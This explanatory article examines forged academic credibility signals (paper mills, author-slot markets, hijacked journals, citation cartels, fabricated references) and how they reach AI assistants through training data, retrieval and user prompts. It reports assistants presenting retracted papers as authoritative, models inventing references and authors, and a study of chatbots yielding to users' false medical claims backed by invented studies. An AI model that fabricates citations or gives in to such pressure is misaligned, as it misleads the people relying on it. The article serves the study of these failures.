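# Forged academic credibility signals and AI assistants

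## What is an academic credibility signal, and why does it matter to an AI assistant?

An academic credibility signal is a sign, separate from the evidence itself, that a scientific claim deserves trust, such as the name of the journal that published it, the number of papers that cite it, or the university its authors list as their affiliation. Readers rely on these signals because checking the evidence can take days and specialist training, while reading a journal's name takes a second. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now do part of this reading for people, and the same signals, all of which forgers can fake, appear in their training text and in the documents they look up.

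In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, research fraud investigators McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation". The paper looks sound because it appeared in an established journal and has 529 citations, but the journal retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. Sixty of the citations came after that date, so some human researchers probably missed the retraction too. When McIntosh and Agrawal asked about soy labels and taste, ChatGPT chose a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink and described it as peer-reviewed, although its journal had retracted it in April 2017.

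Two hand-picked questions can't give a rate, but *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports rates from a small trial. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. When asked for an overview of a paper's topic, Microsoft Copilot presented the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases, ChatGPT 5 in 3, and SciSpace, a tool built for research, in 8. Those versions are now more than a year old, but McIntosh and Agrawal's results from October 2026 suggest that the problem persists.

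### What the common signals record

*Peer review* means that a journal sends a manuscript to other researchers in the field before deciding whether to publish it. These experts mostly check the text, although people take "peer-reviewed" to mean that they checked the work. Three specialists in bogus papers explain in Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature* that reviewers are volunteers who typically assume the research is real and don't look for fraud.

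A database *indexes* a journal when it lists the journal's articles and makes them searchable. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Clarivate's Web of Science cover all of science, while PubMed covers medicine and biology. Universities treat a listing as a sign of quality. In Egypt, according to Popular Science, studies in journals indexed by Scopus or Web of Science are exempt from further scrutiny when their authors apply for promotion. But the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs PubMed, decides which publications to admit and after that does not judge the quality of individual articles.

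A *DOI* (digital object identifier) is a string of characters that a publisher registers for an article so that links to it keep working when its web address changes. A DOI shows only that somebody registered a record, but it looks official, and readers easily mistake it for a mark of approval.

A *citation count* is the number of later papers that list a given paper in their references. Readers take a high count to mean that other researchers found the work useful. The count also includes citations by critics, by the authors themselves and, as in the TIGIT case, by people citing a paper that is no longer considered valid.

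An *affiliation* is the institution printed under an author's name. It suggests that the institution employs the author and would answer for misconduct, but authors supply it themselves. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers on which at least one author lists the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network". The name belongs to a scheme that sells authorship, and no such network of scientists exists. Clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents still cite the papers. According to *Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study of the scheme, participating authors also cited one another and thanked a fake funder, so one invention supported several credibility signals.

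A *retraction*, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, is the one negative signal here. The absence of a retraction is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. Journals had retracted about 55,000 papers by Popular Science's count, but people who screen the literature for fraud estimate that several hundred thousand fakes may be in circulation. One group identified 712 problematic genetics papers, 97% of which remained uncorrected.

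### Why a signal has to cost something

The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory of signals for job markets. Nobel Prize Outreach's *A. Michael Spence* describes education as a signal of productivity in those markets. An employer can't observe ability directly, and a degree helps only if it is harder for a weak candidate to earn than for a strong one. If everybody could get one with equal ease, everybody would, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

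Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, carried the argument over to journals. In their model a scientist has either a good paper or a poor one. Publishing in a high-ranking journal pays *B* and publishing in a low-ranking one pays *b*, which is less. The high-ranking journal accepts good papers with probability $P_h$ and poor ones with the lower probability $P_l$, and submitting there costs *C*. If *C* is zero, the scientist should try the high-ranking journal with everything. Authors sort themselves honestly only when

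$$P_h(B-b) > C > P_l(B-b),$$

that is, when the cost is low enough to be worth paying for a good paper and too high to be worth paying for a poor one.

The effort required can also differ between good and poor papers, and this version fits forgery better. If a high-ranking journal is worth 10 units more than a low-ranking one, and it accepts half of the good papers and a tenth of the poor ones, submitting is worth an average of 5 units for a good paper and 1 for a poor one. If writing up good work takes half a unit of effort and dressing up poor work takes 2, only good papers are worth submitting. If a new service then cuts the effort of dressing up poor work to half a unit, poor papers become worth submitting too, even though the journal and the honest authors have changed nothing.

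Suppose nine in ten sound papers carry a credibility signal, but only one in ten fakes does. Seeing the signal then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by nine. Once nine in ten fakes carry it too, seeing it no longer changes the odds.

Good prose has already become a less reliable signal of quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) and used word statistics to estimate which authors had written with a language model. More complex writing went with a better chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Eventual publication is a rough stand-in for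 quality, and the method for spotting AI text makes mistakes. The data also stop in June 2024, so the size of the effect today is unknown, though writing has become easier to produce since then.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely on pedigree and affiliation instead. A model by Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, formalizes this worry. Readers with limited attention can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. Reputation is the probability that an author's paper is correct, and checking is worthwhile only when that probability is middling. As writing gets easier and papers pile up, this middle band shrinks from both ends. In the limit, readers check a vanishing share of papers and trust any author whose reputation exceeds *D*/(*V*+*D*), where *V* is the value of using a correct result and *D* is the damage from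 using a wrong one. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the cutoff is two thirds. Kuhle assumes that reputations are given and accurate. If they can be forged, the loss of one signal makes the problem worse, because readers put more weight on the remaining signals and forgers gain more by faking them.

Journal names can lose their value as credibility signals too. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) model the value of a journal's endorsement as its full career value multiplied by the share of endorsed papers that are genuine. Good authors submit because the endorsement is valuable, and their submissions help keep it valuable. In their model, the state in which good authors keep submitting disappears abruptly once the amount of endorsed junk passes a certain level.

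Both are theoretical models, and Kuhle's can also produce the opposite result. If AI reduces the effort of checking a paper faster than the effort of writing one, readers check more authors, including unknown ones.

### False claims and forged provenance

Provenance is the record of who wrote a document, who published it and what has happened to it since. A document's claim can be wrong even when its provenance is accurate. For example, the retracted TIGIT paper did appear in the journal it names, but there was a problem with its data.

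A forged source can accompany a true claim or a false one. An assistant might correctly tell a user that smoking causes lung cancer, but cite a study that doesn't exist. The test prompts in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how chatbots yield to users on medical questions, support a false medical claim with a "recent study" in a made-up journal or guidelines from a made-up organisation.

People confuse fake references with false claims, but different checks catch them. Looking up a reference exposes a made-up journal or a nonexistent smoking study, but it won't catch bad data in a real paper unless it also turns up a retraction. Comparing a claim with what is already known won't catch a fake reference attached to a true claim. This also makes experiments easy to misread. If an assistant rejects a false claim from an invented journal, it may have detected that the claim was false without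 detecting that the journal was invented.

Forged evidence does not prove a claim false. According to Popular Science, two cancer researchers at Wayne State University tried to build on a 2018 paper about a molecule called SNHG1 and found no sign of the link it reported. The journal later withdrew the paper over falsified materials or data. SNHG1 did turn out to play some part in prostate cancer, but not in the way the paper had suggested.

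### How papers get into an assistant's answers

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers when its predictions are off. After training, the model consists of those numbers, not a collection of papers labeled by status. If the training text contains a famous paper, hundreds of later papers that cite it approvingly and one retraction notice, the approving citations far outnumber the notice.

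Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested what models retain without internet access. Thelwall gave GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 72B the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, and in more than 80% of cases the models answered that the article had not been retracted. A journal also cannot remove a paper from a model that has already been trained. Labenbacher and colleagues conclude that developers will have to check answers after the model has generated them.

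Retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged. The assistant runs a search, fetches some documents and adds their text to what the model reads before it answers. A *research agent*, which companies sell as "deep research", repeats this step tens or hundreds of times, choosing each new search partly from what it has just read, and then writes a report with citations. Retrieval could fix the retraction problem, since a search can find a notice published that morning, but it also exposes the model to text from anyone who can publish a web page. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such systems leave the model to decide what to believe, using its own implicit sense of a source's authority, consistency and timeliness. At that step, a journal name or an impressive affiliation can influence the model much as it influences a person.

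Agreement between documents is also a credibility signal, but a fragile one. In Kuhle's model, an AI summary reports the majority view of a large literature. If careful papers are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, the summary is reliably right as long as fewer than 37.5% of the papers copy one AI's answer. Above that share, the summary is right only as often as that AI.

The last way a forged signal can reach the assistant is through the user's own prompt. In one template in *Why LLMs Give In*, the user disputes the answer the model just gave by citing the invented study. The user may not be lying, since someone who read about the study on a wellness site and pasted the reference into the chat would produce the same text.

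A forged paper can reach an AI assistant through training data, retrieved documents or the prompt, and the remedies differ. A forgery in the training data affects everyone who uses the model and may last until the developer trains another one. A forgery among the retrieved documents affects the people whose questions bring it up, and a filter can stop it before the model reads it. A forgery in the prompt affects only one conversation, but it reaches the model without passing through a search engine or database.

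### Who makes the forgeries

Many forged credibility signals come from businesses that have no interest in AI. Paper mills sell fabricated papers, or a place on the author list, to researchers who need publications to keep a job or win promotion. An Egyptian academic who wants a full professorship, for example, needs at least five publications in two years. The buyer hardly cares whether anybody reads the paper, but it ends up in databases that doctors and AI assistants search, where it can lead to harm that nobody intended. According to Popular Science, prescriptions of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin surged early in the COVID-19 pandemic after apparently favourable studies, nearly all of which later showed signs of fakery.

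Other forgers aim at AI systems. Some are researchers probing for weaknesses, like those behind the invented disease bixonimania. It is hard to know how many have worse motives. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on research agents and related systems, and of defences against those attacks, and found none that ran a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product. But the shortage of documented campaigns isn't very reassuring. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when an assistant's health advice does harm, no record exists outside the company's platform and no independent researcher can measure the consequences.

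Language models can also produce forgeries without anyone intending to deceive. They invent references because training them to continue text makes them good at producing a plausible author, title and journal. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) followed an audit by the same team, which searched open-access biomedical papers and flagged thousands of suspected fabrications. One paper on urinary surgery had 18 among its 30 references. Typically, a believable but nonexistent title came with an identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have missed the problem. Luo and colleagues include such cases in their scheme of threats, at the level "no adversary", because the harm and many of the defences are the same as for deliberate forgery. Once a journal has printed an invented reference,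 other assistants can find it in a real paper with real provenance.

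## How do paper mills and fake journals produce credible-looking papers?

In March 2024 a business that appears to operate in Iraq advertised places on the author list of a paper about solar energy and home batteries. Its Telegram message named the target journal, *Energy Systems*, along with the journal's citation scores and its listings in Scopus and Web of Science. Second place cost 600 US dollars, third 500, fourth 400 and sixth 350, while fifth was already booked. According to the advert, the manuscript had already passed revision. In September 2024 the journal published a paper with the same title, as Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* reports.

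A matching title doesn't prove that anyone paid. Springer Nature, which publishes the journal, told Retraction Watch that it would investigate and that adverts are an unreliable guide to where a paper will appear. But if the advert was accurate, the manuscript existed and the journal had been chosen before most of the authors were added.

### Writing the manuscript

The psychologist Dorothy Bishop explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Industrialized Cheating in Academic Publishing* that plausible mill papers often start from a genuine paper, which the mill then alters. A physician in Cairo described the same method to Popular Science: taking a published study, changing the disease or the type of surgery, and shifting the numbers slightly. The copy keeps the structure and vocabulary of real research, so the mill needs little effort to give the buyer a first credibility signal,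 a paper that looks competent.

Some fields suit this method better than others. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong et al., PNAS, 2025) compares six subfields of RNA biology. Journals corrected between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in all six, which suggests that published work was re-examined about equally often. But retraction rates were about 0.1% for the gene-editing technique CRISPR-Cas9 and peaked at around 4% for long noncoding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. Those two subfields offer many possible pairings of molecule and disease, and in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Richardson (2025) surmises that mills prefer fields where they can slot new elements into a formula. The SNHG1 paper that misled the Wayne State researchers belongs to this literature. One of those researchers read some 150 papers on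 SNHG1 and cancer and concluded that most looked fake, Popular Science reports. Some described reagents that were gibberish or that targeted a different gene.

Mills also reuse images. For the PNAS study, Richardson and colleagues collected reports of duplicated images from PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers, and linked any two papers that shared an image. The resulting network had 2,213 papers, with 622 in the largest connected group. Tightly linked papers tended to come out at about the same time and from the same publishers. We would expect this pattern if a mill used one stock of images and placed its papers in batches. Journals had retracted only 34% of the papers in the network, although a shared image usually means that at least one of the experiments did not happen as described.

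Language models have probably changed the production of papers more than any other step in a paper mill's work. Brian Perron, a professor of social work who has written about paper mills, told Retraction Watch that the mills are probably using AI to produce papers while still handling the administrative work of getting them published. If Perron is right, customers are now paying mostly for that administrative work.

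### Selling the author list

*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) is the largest structured record of this market, with 18,710 advertisements posted by seven businesses between March 2020 and April 2026. The businesses operate from, or have registered in, India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The median price of first authorship on an article is 788 dollars, and prices range from 57 to 5,631 dollars. Later places cost less, with a median of 676 dollars for second and 420 for fifth. Buying all five places on a five-author paper would cost about 3,000 dollars (Richardson, 2026, *A scientific paper will cost you around $800*). The Indian business charged no more than 200 dollars for any place on an article, while the Russian one charged the highest prices.

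The buyer gets a line on a CV, and its value depends on where the paper appears. Of the 18,710 adverts, 12,012 (64%) mention Scopus or one of its metrics, and 5,136 (27%) mention Web of Science. Only 21 mention PubMed or MEDLINE, the more selective medical index within PubMed. Four of the seven businesses never name the journal, but they often give its indexing and approximate rank, such as "Scopus Q1", the top quarter of journals in a field. In effect, they are selling the credibility signal. The Russian business posted 12,915 of the adverts, so the percentages mostly describe that one seller. One of its contracts offers third place in the author list of a paper about nanomaterials for 41,000 roubles, then roughly 560 dollars. The contract guarantees indexing in Scopus and Web of Science, and treats the job as done once the journal confirms acceptance.

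When that business found out that researchers were monitoring its website, it added 17,763 fake contracts, more than twice the number of real ones, with article titles derived from papers that other people had already published. Anyone who matched the titles to the literature without noticing the fakes could have accused thousands of innocent authors. Richardson and colleagues could identify the fake contracts because these listed a price of zero and had no working purchase button.

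The researchers chose channels that were public and easy to process, their sample includes no businesses from China or Iran, and they can't tell which sales went through. Richardson describes a separate study that does connect adverts to publications. Abalkina and three colleagues gathered more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels and searched for the titles in conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering association. They found 1,720 matching papers in 286 proceedings. At one conference, such papers made up 23.5% of the total.

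Customers also make a mill's papers look credible, since most use their real names and employers, and a reader who looks them up will find a real scholar. According to research presented at the Peer Review Congress, 44% of the scholars on papers from a mill called Tanu.pro held top university positions such as professor or head of department, compared with 30% in a control group.

### Getting past peer review

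A paper mill can get a paper through peer review by supplying the reviewers, and the buyer can then truthfully say that the paper went through the journal's review process. Abalkina noticed that the corresponding author of a psychology paper on youth extremism worked at a Russian university but used an email domain from India. Retraction Watch's *How fishy email addresses tipped off a sleuth to a paper mill* (2023) describes how this pattern led to hundreds of suspect papers. Abalkina and Bishop, in *Paper mills*, traced six of them, all from the paper mill Tanu.pro, to the *Journal of Community Psychology*, a reputable Wiley title. In one case the mill recommended two reviewers who did not exist, and the journal received superficial, favourable reports under both names on the same day.

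Others approach journal editors. The managing editor of a small Brazilian physiotherapy journal received a series of proposals after Scopus listed the journal, according to Popular Science. An administrator at an Iraqi university offered $500 for each accepted paper, and later said the money was for publication fees. An Egyptian lecturer asked for a 30% commission on the fees from papers he sent. He had made the same offer to about 280 journals.

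This editor refused, but the PNAS study found statistical evidence that others cooperate. The journal PLOS ONE names the editor who accepted each paper, and by late 2023 it had retracted 702 of its 276,956 papers. That is about one in 400, so an editor who accepted 100 papers would be expected to have about 0.25 retractions. Richardson and colleagues calculated how likely each of 18,329 editors was to have their number of retractions by chance, allowing for changes in the retraction rate over the years. They did the same for critical comments on PubPeer. With so many editors, some will look bad by chance, so they set the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms at 5%.

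This, together with a check on who handled whose submissions, flagged 45 editors. They made up 0.25% of all editors and handled 1.3% of the papers, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Some of that concentration is expected, because the method used retractions to identify them. But it didn't require editors to have had their own papers retracted, and 25 of the 45 had. Editors in one cluster, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to each other, and PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the papers they accepted. The data can't show whether anyone was paid, because colleagues informally doing one another favours would produce much the same pattern as a paper mill paying editors.

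Special issues, themed collections that a journal hands to guest editors from outside its staff, make it easier for paper mills to publish. According to Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, some guest editors invited acquaintances to submit, ignored quality and used their networks to secure good reviews. The largest known case is Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023) reports that Hindawi announced more than 500 retractions in September 2022 and another 1,200 in April 2023. The total passed 8,000 later that year. Wiley has retracted more than 11,300 papers in total and closed 19 of the worst affected journals, according to Popular Science. Medical Brief reports that Wiley also dropped the Hindawi name and expected to lose 35 to 40 million dollars of revenue in one year.

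Hindawi has retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers it published and Elsevier about 4, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), which uses the Retraction Watch database. These rates are a poor measure of how many fakes each publisher printed, because they also depend on how hard a publisher looks for problems and how willing it is to retract. Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* recently retracted 120 papers for manipulated peer review in guest-edited special issues, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest*.

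### Publication, indexing and brokers

Once the paper is published, the buyer gains the journal's name, a DOI and a database listing without further work by the mill. The paper can then receive citations, which some sellers also offer. A database can remove the listing by de-indexing the journal, but sellers have adapted to that.

In the PNAS study, Richardson and colleagues followed one of them, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), an Indian broker whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. Archived copies of the site show that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, with 188 different titles over the whole period. Of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals on the list in 2020, Scopus later dropped 13 (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of de-indexed titles and then replaced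 them with new ones, a practice the researchers call "journal hopping". The articles often had nothing to do with the journal's subject. One about roasting hazelnuts appeared in a journal on HIV care, and in the five journals the team examined closely, between 34% and 98.7% of articles fell outside the stated scope.

De-indexing a journal comes too late to undo much of this, since papers already published stay in some databases. De-indexing is also rare, with Scopus and Web of Science each dropping around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

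Richardson and colleagues pooled 32,786 papers that experts had flagged as likely mill products. The yearly number doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and scientific papers as a whole every 15. Over a decade, that would mean a hundredfold increase in suspected mill papers and a 1.6-fold increase in all papers. Such growth can't continue for long, and part of it may reflect better detection, as the team acknowledges. The projections start in 2020, so the trend behind them predates ChatGPT. The estimate that journals will eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected mill papers is better supported, because journals had retracted 28.7% of those in the corpus at the time of the study.

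The pooled papers are surely a small part of the total. Adam Day, whose company screens manuscripts for publishers, told Popular Science that mills may have produced as many as 2% of the several million works published in 2022. That one year's output would be larger than all the pooled papers combined. For cancer research, *Shining the Spotlight* (Nissen, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 10% from a machine-learning screen.

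### Questionable and hijacked journals

A mill that can't get a paper into a legitimate journal can publish it in a questionable or hijacked one. A questionable journal has its own title and website, charges authors a fee, and does little or none of the peer review it advertises. A hijacked journal is a fraudulent website that uses the title and registration number (ISSN) of a real journal. Looking up a questionable journal leads to its own record, which may contain warnings, but looking up a hijacked journal can lead to the good record of the journal it imitates.

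Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* describes two ways to hijack a journal. The hijacker can build a second website for an existing journal, which works best when the original appears only in print or in a local language, because the fake may then be the only version people find online. The hijacker can also wait for a journal's web domain to expire and register it. When the *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing, a fraudulent publisher took over its old domain, accepted hundreds of papers from many disciplines and got them indexed in Web of Science.

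A hijacker's papers can enter an index under the approval it gave the original journal. Abalkina found 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus since 2013. In 33 cases Scopus listed unauthorized papers under the real journal's name, in 23 its link to the journal's homepage led to the fake, and in 11 both happened. Seadle reports in *Hijackers Target Scopus* that Scopus eventually deleted all its homepage links. To make a new site look established, hijackers also fill its archive with papers copied from other hijacked journals or written by AI, often behind a paywall so that nobody can read them.

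The fees can be as low as 25 dollars per article, but hijackers can make money by publishing many articles. Abalkina estimated in an interview with Retraction Watch that a hijacked journal with papers in Scopus could earn more than a million dollars within months. Some hijackers find customers through paper mills and others email researchers directly, so an author in a hijacked journal may have been tricked into thinking it was real.

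Retraction Watch now lists more than 450 hijacked journals, up from just over 100 when Abalkina started the list in May 2022. Some of the listed websites have since shut down, but the list also leaves out any hijacked journals that nobody has reported.

### Invented authors

Some papers have authors who don't exist. In November 2025, Federico Germani, who studies disinformation at the University of Zurich, found his name on a manuscript he had never seen, and could find no trace of his supposed co-authors. Germani suggested to Horizons that mills may post such papers as samples for future customers and add a scientist from a well-known university for credibility. Abalkina told the magazine that false identities can also serve as editors or reviewers, which puts no real person at risk if the scheme is exposed.

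Language models readily produce such names and also invent co-authors for real papers. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, listed a paper's authors, 34% of the names in first position and 76% of those in tenth were wrong.

The invented names also recur often enough to be traceable. In *The Ghost Couple* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung, from Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw and the University of Warsaw, asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts, using 30 prompts for each kind of request. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers about a single expert. When asked for two people, it paired her with Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne 93% of the time. Vasquez appears less often in newer Claude models, at 6% in Sonnet 4.6 and 10% in Opus 4.7. Brzozowski and Chung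 attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by the developer, but a change in training data could have had the same effect.

They then looked for these names in academic databases. One paper credited to Elara Voss, a name the GPT models often generate, lists an affiliation with Germany's Max Planck institutes. The largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where researchers can upload their work and receive a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journal titles, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*, neither of which has a genuine publisher record, and found 1,655 papers. The uploaders had given publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps, which uploaders can't alter, show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with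 77 papers, although they hadn't searched for her name.

Both journals also have working websites, one of which claims the ISSN of a real Chinese journal. The sites issue DOIs that do not resolve. Whoever is behind the scheme obtained real DOIs by uploading to Zenodo, and these still look credible when a reader clicks on them.

A name alone can't show that an author is invented, because real people are called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Brzozowski and Chung can't rule out that a few of the authors they suspect are real researchers. Most of the other frequent names in the Zenodo collection are not ones that any model is known to produce by default, so the evidence against those papers is their nonexistent journals and false dates. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655, but any database that imports DOI records can pick them up.

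## How are citations faked?

When a paper mill has just placed a paper, the buyer has a journal name and a DOI but no citations. Forgers can supply citations too. Cartels, citation sellers and dishonest publishers add citations to existing papers, which raises an author's or journal's citation count. Citing papers that don't exist usually raises nobody's count, but it makes the citing paper look better supported than it is.

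### Citation cartels

A citation cartel is a group of authors or journals that cite one another far more than their subject matter explains. Journals benefit mainly from a higher impact factor, which many institutions treat as a measure of quality. Clarivate's *JCR Reference Guide 2025* (2025) defines the impact factor as the number of citations a journal receives in one year to items from the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years.

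Suppose four journals each publish 50 articles a year, and each receives 100 citations that fall within this window. Each has 100 articles in the window, so each has an impact factor of 1.0. The editors then agree that every journal will cite recent articles in each of the other three 20 more times a year. Every journal gains 60 citations:

$$\frac{100 + 3 \times 20}{100} = 1.6$$

This requires each journal to add 60 references across 50 articles, or just over one per article. No journal cites itself more than before, so a check for self-citation won't detect the scheme. Each partner supplies only 20 of a journal's 160 citations (12.5%). If two journals produced the same increase by citing only each other, each would supply 37.5% of the other's citations, which is much easier to notice. But only citations to articles from the last two years raise the impact factor, so a cartel trying to raise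 it has to concentrate its citations on those years, which creates a detectable pattern.

Clarivate looks for this pattern, which it calls "citation stacking", and withholds a journal's impact factor when it finds stacking or too much self-citation. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) names 20 journals, 16 for self-citation and four, in two pairs, for stacking. *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations behind the impact factor of *Chemical Methodologies*, and 87% of all its citations to that journal fell within the two-year window used to calculate the impact factor. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% for the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, with 83% in the window. These figures show an abnormal flow of citations but not an agreement, since a few busy authors could cause such a flow without the editors'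 knowledge. A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024) that the company does not "presume a motive".

Clarivate suppressed eight journals in its 2026 release, its editor-in-chief for Web of Science, Nandita Quaderi, told Zhang Nan (2026) in *China Science Daily*. The release covers 22,643 journals, according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026). The drop from 20 suppressed journals to eight doesn't necessarily mean that there are fewer cartels. The yearly number has varied, from 33 for self-citation in 2020 to three in 2022 and 17 in 2024, when Clarivate had just added some 7,200 journals to the report. It also depends on where Clarivate sets its thresholds, and a cartel that spreads its citations over enough partners can stay below them. Suppressed journals aren't immediately dropped from Web of Science either, so somebody who only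 checks whether a journal is listed there will see nothing wrong.

Groups of authors can inflate their citation counts by citing one another. Clarivate left mathematics out of its 2023 list of highly cited researchers for this reason. Mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so a small group can push its own papers into the field's top 1%.

### Bought citations and sneaked references

An author who isn't in a citation cartel can buy citations instead. Hazem Ibrahim and three colleagues tested this in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024). They invented a scientist, contacted a citation-boosting service in the scientist's name, and bought 50 citations for 300 dollars. Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, counts citations from a wide range of documents, including preprints, so a seller doesn't need to publish in a selective journal.

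Purchases like this inflate an individual's citation totals, and a buyer who chooses carefully doesn't need many to raise their *h-index*. This popular score for researchers is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Someone with ten papers cited nine times each has an h-index of 9. One more citation for each paper raises it to 10 and costs 60 dollars in total at that seller's price.

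A publisher can add citations without changing any article. When it registers a DOI, it sends the registration agency, usually Crossref, a file describing the article, including its references. Many databases count citations from these files without checking the article. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2024) describes three journals from one publisher whose files listed references that did not appear in the articles. At least 5,978 of 65,836 recorded references (9%) were missing from the articles, and they mainly benefited two authors. Such references raise citation counts in every database that imports the files, but a reader can detect them only by comparing the file with the article, whose own reference list looks ordinary.

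### References to papers that don't exist

The largest audit of fabricated references in medicine appeared as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles. The papers were published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 and contained 125.6 million references. For the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, the team compared the PubMed record with what the citing paper claimed. Software removed mismatches caused by formatting, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, separated likely fabrications from sloppy versions of real titles. The team then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, the open catalogue OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

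A detection system flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one flagged reference in 2023. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 for January and the first half of February 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so several hundred of the 4,046 may be false alarms. Their check couldn't measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

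Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Many of the papers were recent, and people disagree about the right action. Two former medical journal editors want every such paper retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, would accept a correction when a paper has one or two fabricated references that don't affect its main findings. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two.

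A month earlier, Nature's news team had published a much higher estimate in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). The team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, on a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample came from five large publishers, covered all subjects, and included books and conference papers. The software scored each publication by how many serious problems its references had and how closely these resembled the mistakes in 20,000 papers that the company had generated with AI. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to something that did not seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 were unclear. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of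 them contain an invalid reference.

That is about one publication in 60, compared with one in 458 for the same year in the Lancet audit. Part of the gap arises because Topaz's team looked only at biomedicine, and some other fields use language models more. But the team also checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which probably matters more. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. A language model might have made up the number, or, as a reader suggested under Retraction Watch's report, a publisher's software might have attached the nearest match. Every fabricated reference without a number fell into the 23% that the team set aside. The same reader claims to have found more than 300 suspicious articles just by searching reference lists for papers by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

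A third audit supports this explanation. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles, rather than the identifiers, of 111 million references from three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central. Some real titles fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they measured the share of unmatched titles before language models became popular and counted only the excess over it. For PubMed Central, they estimate 8,140 nonexistent references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers. Across all four collections, they project 146,932 for 2025.

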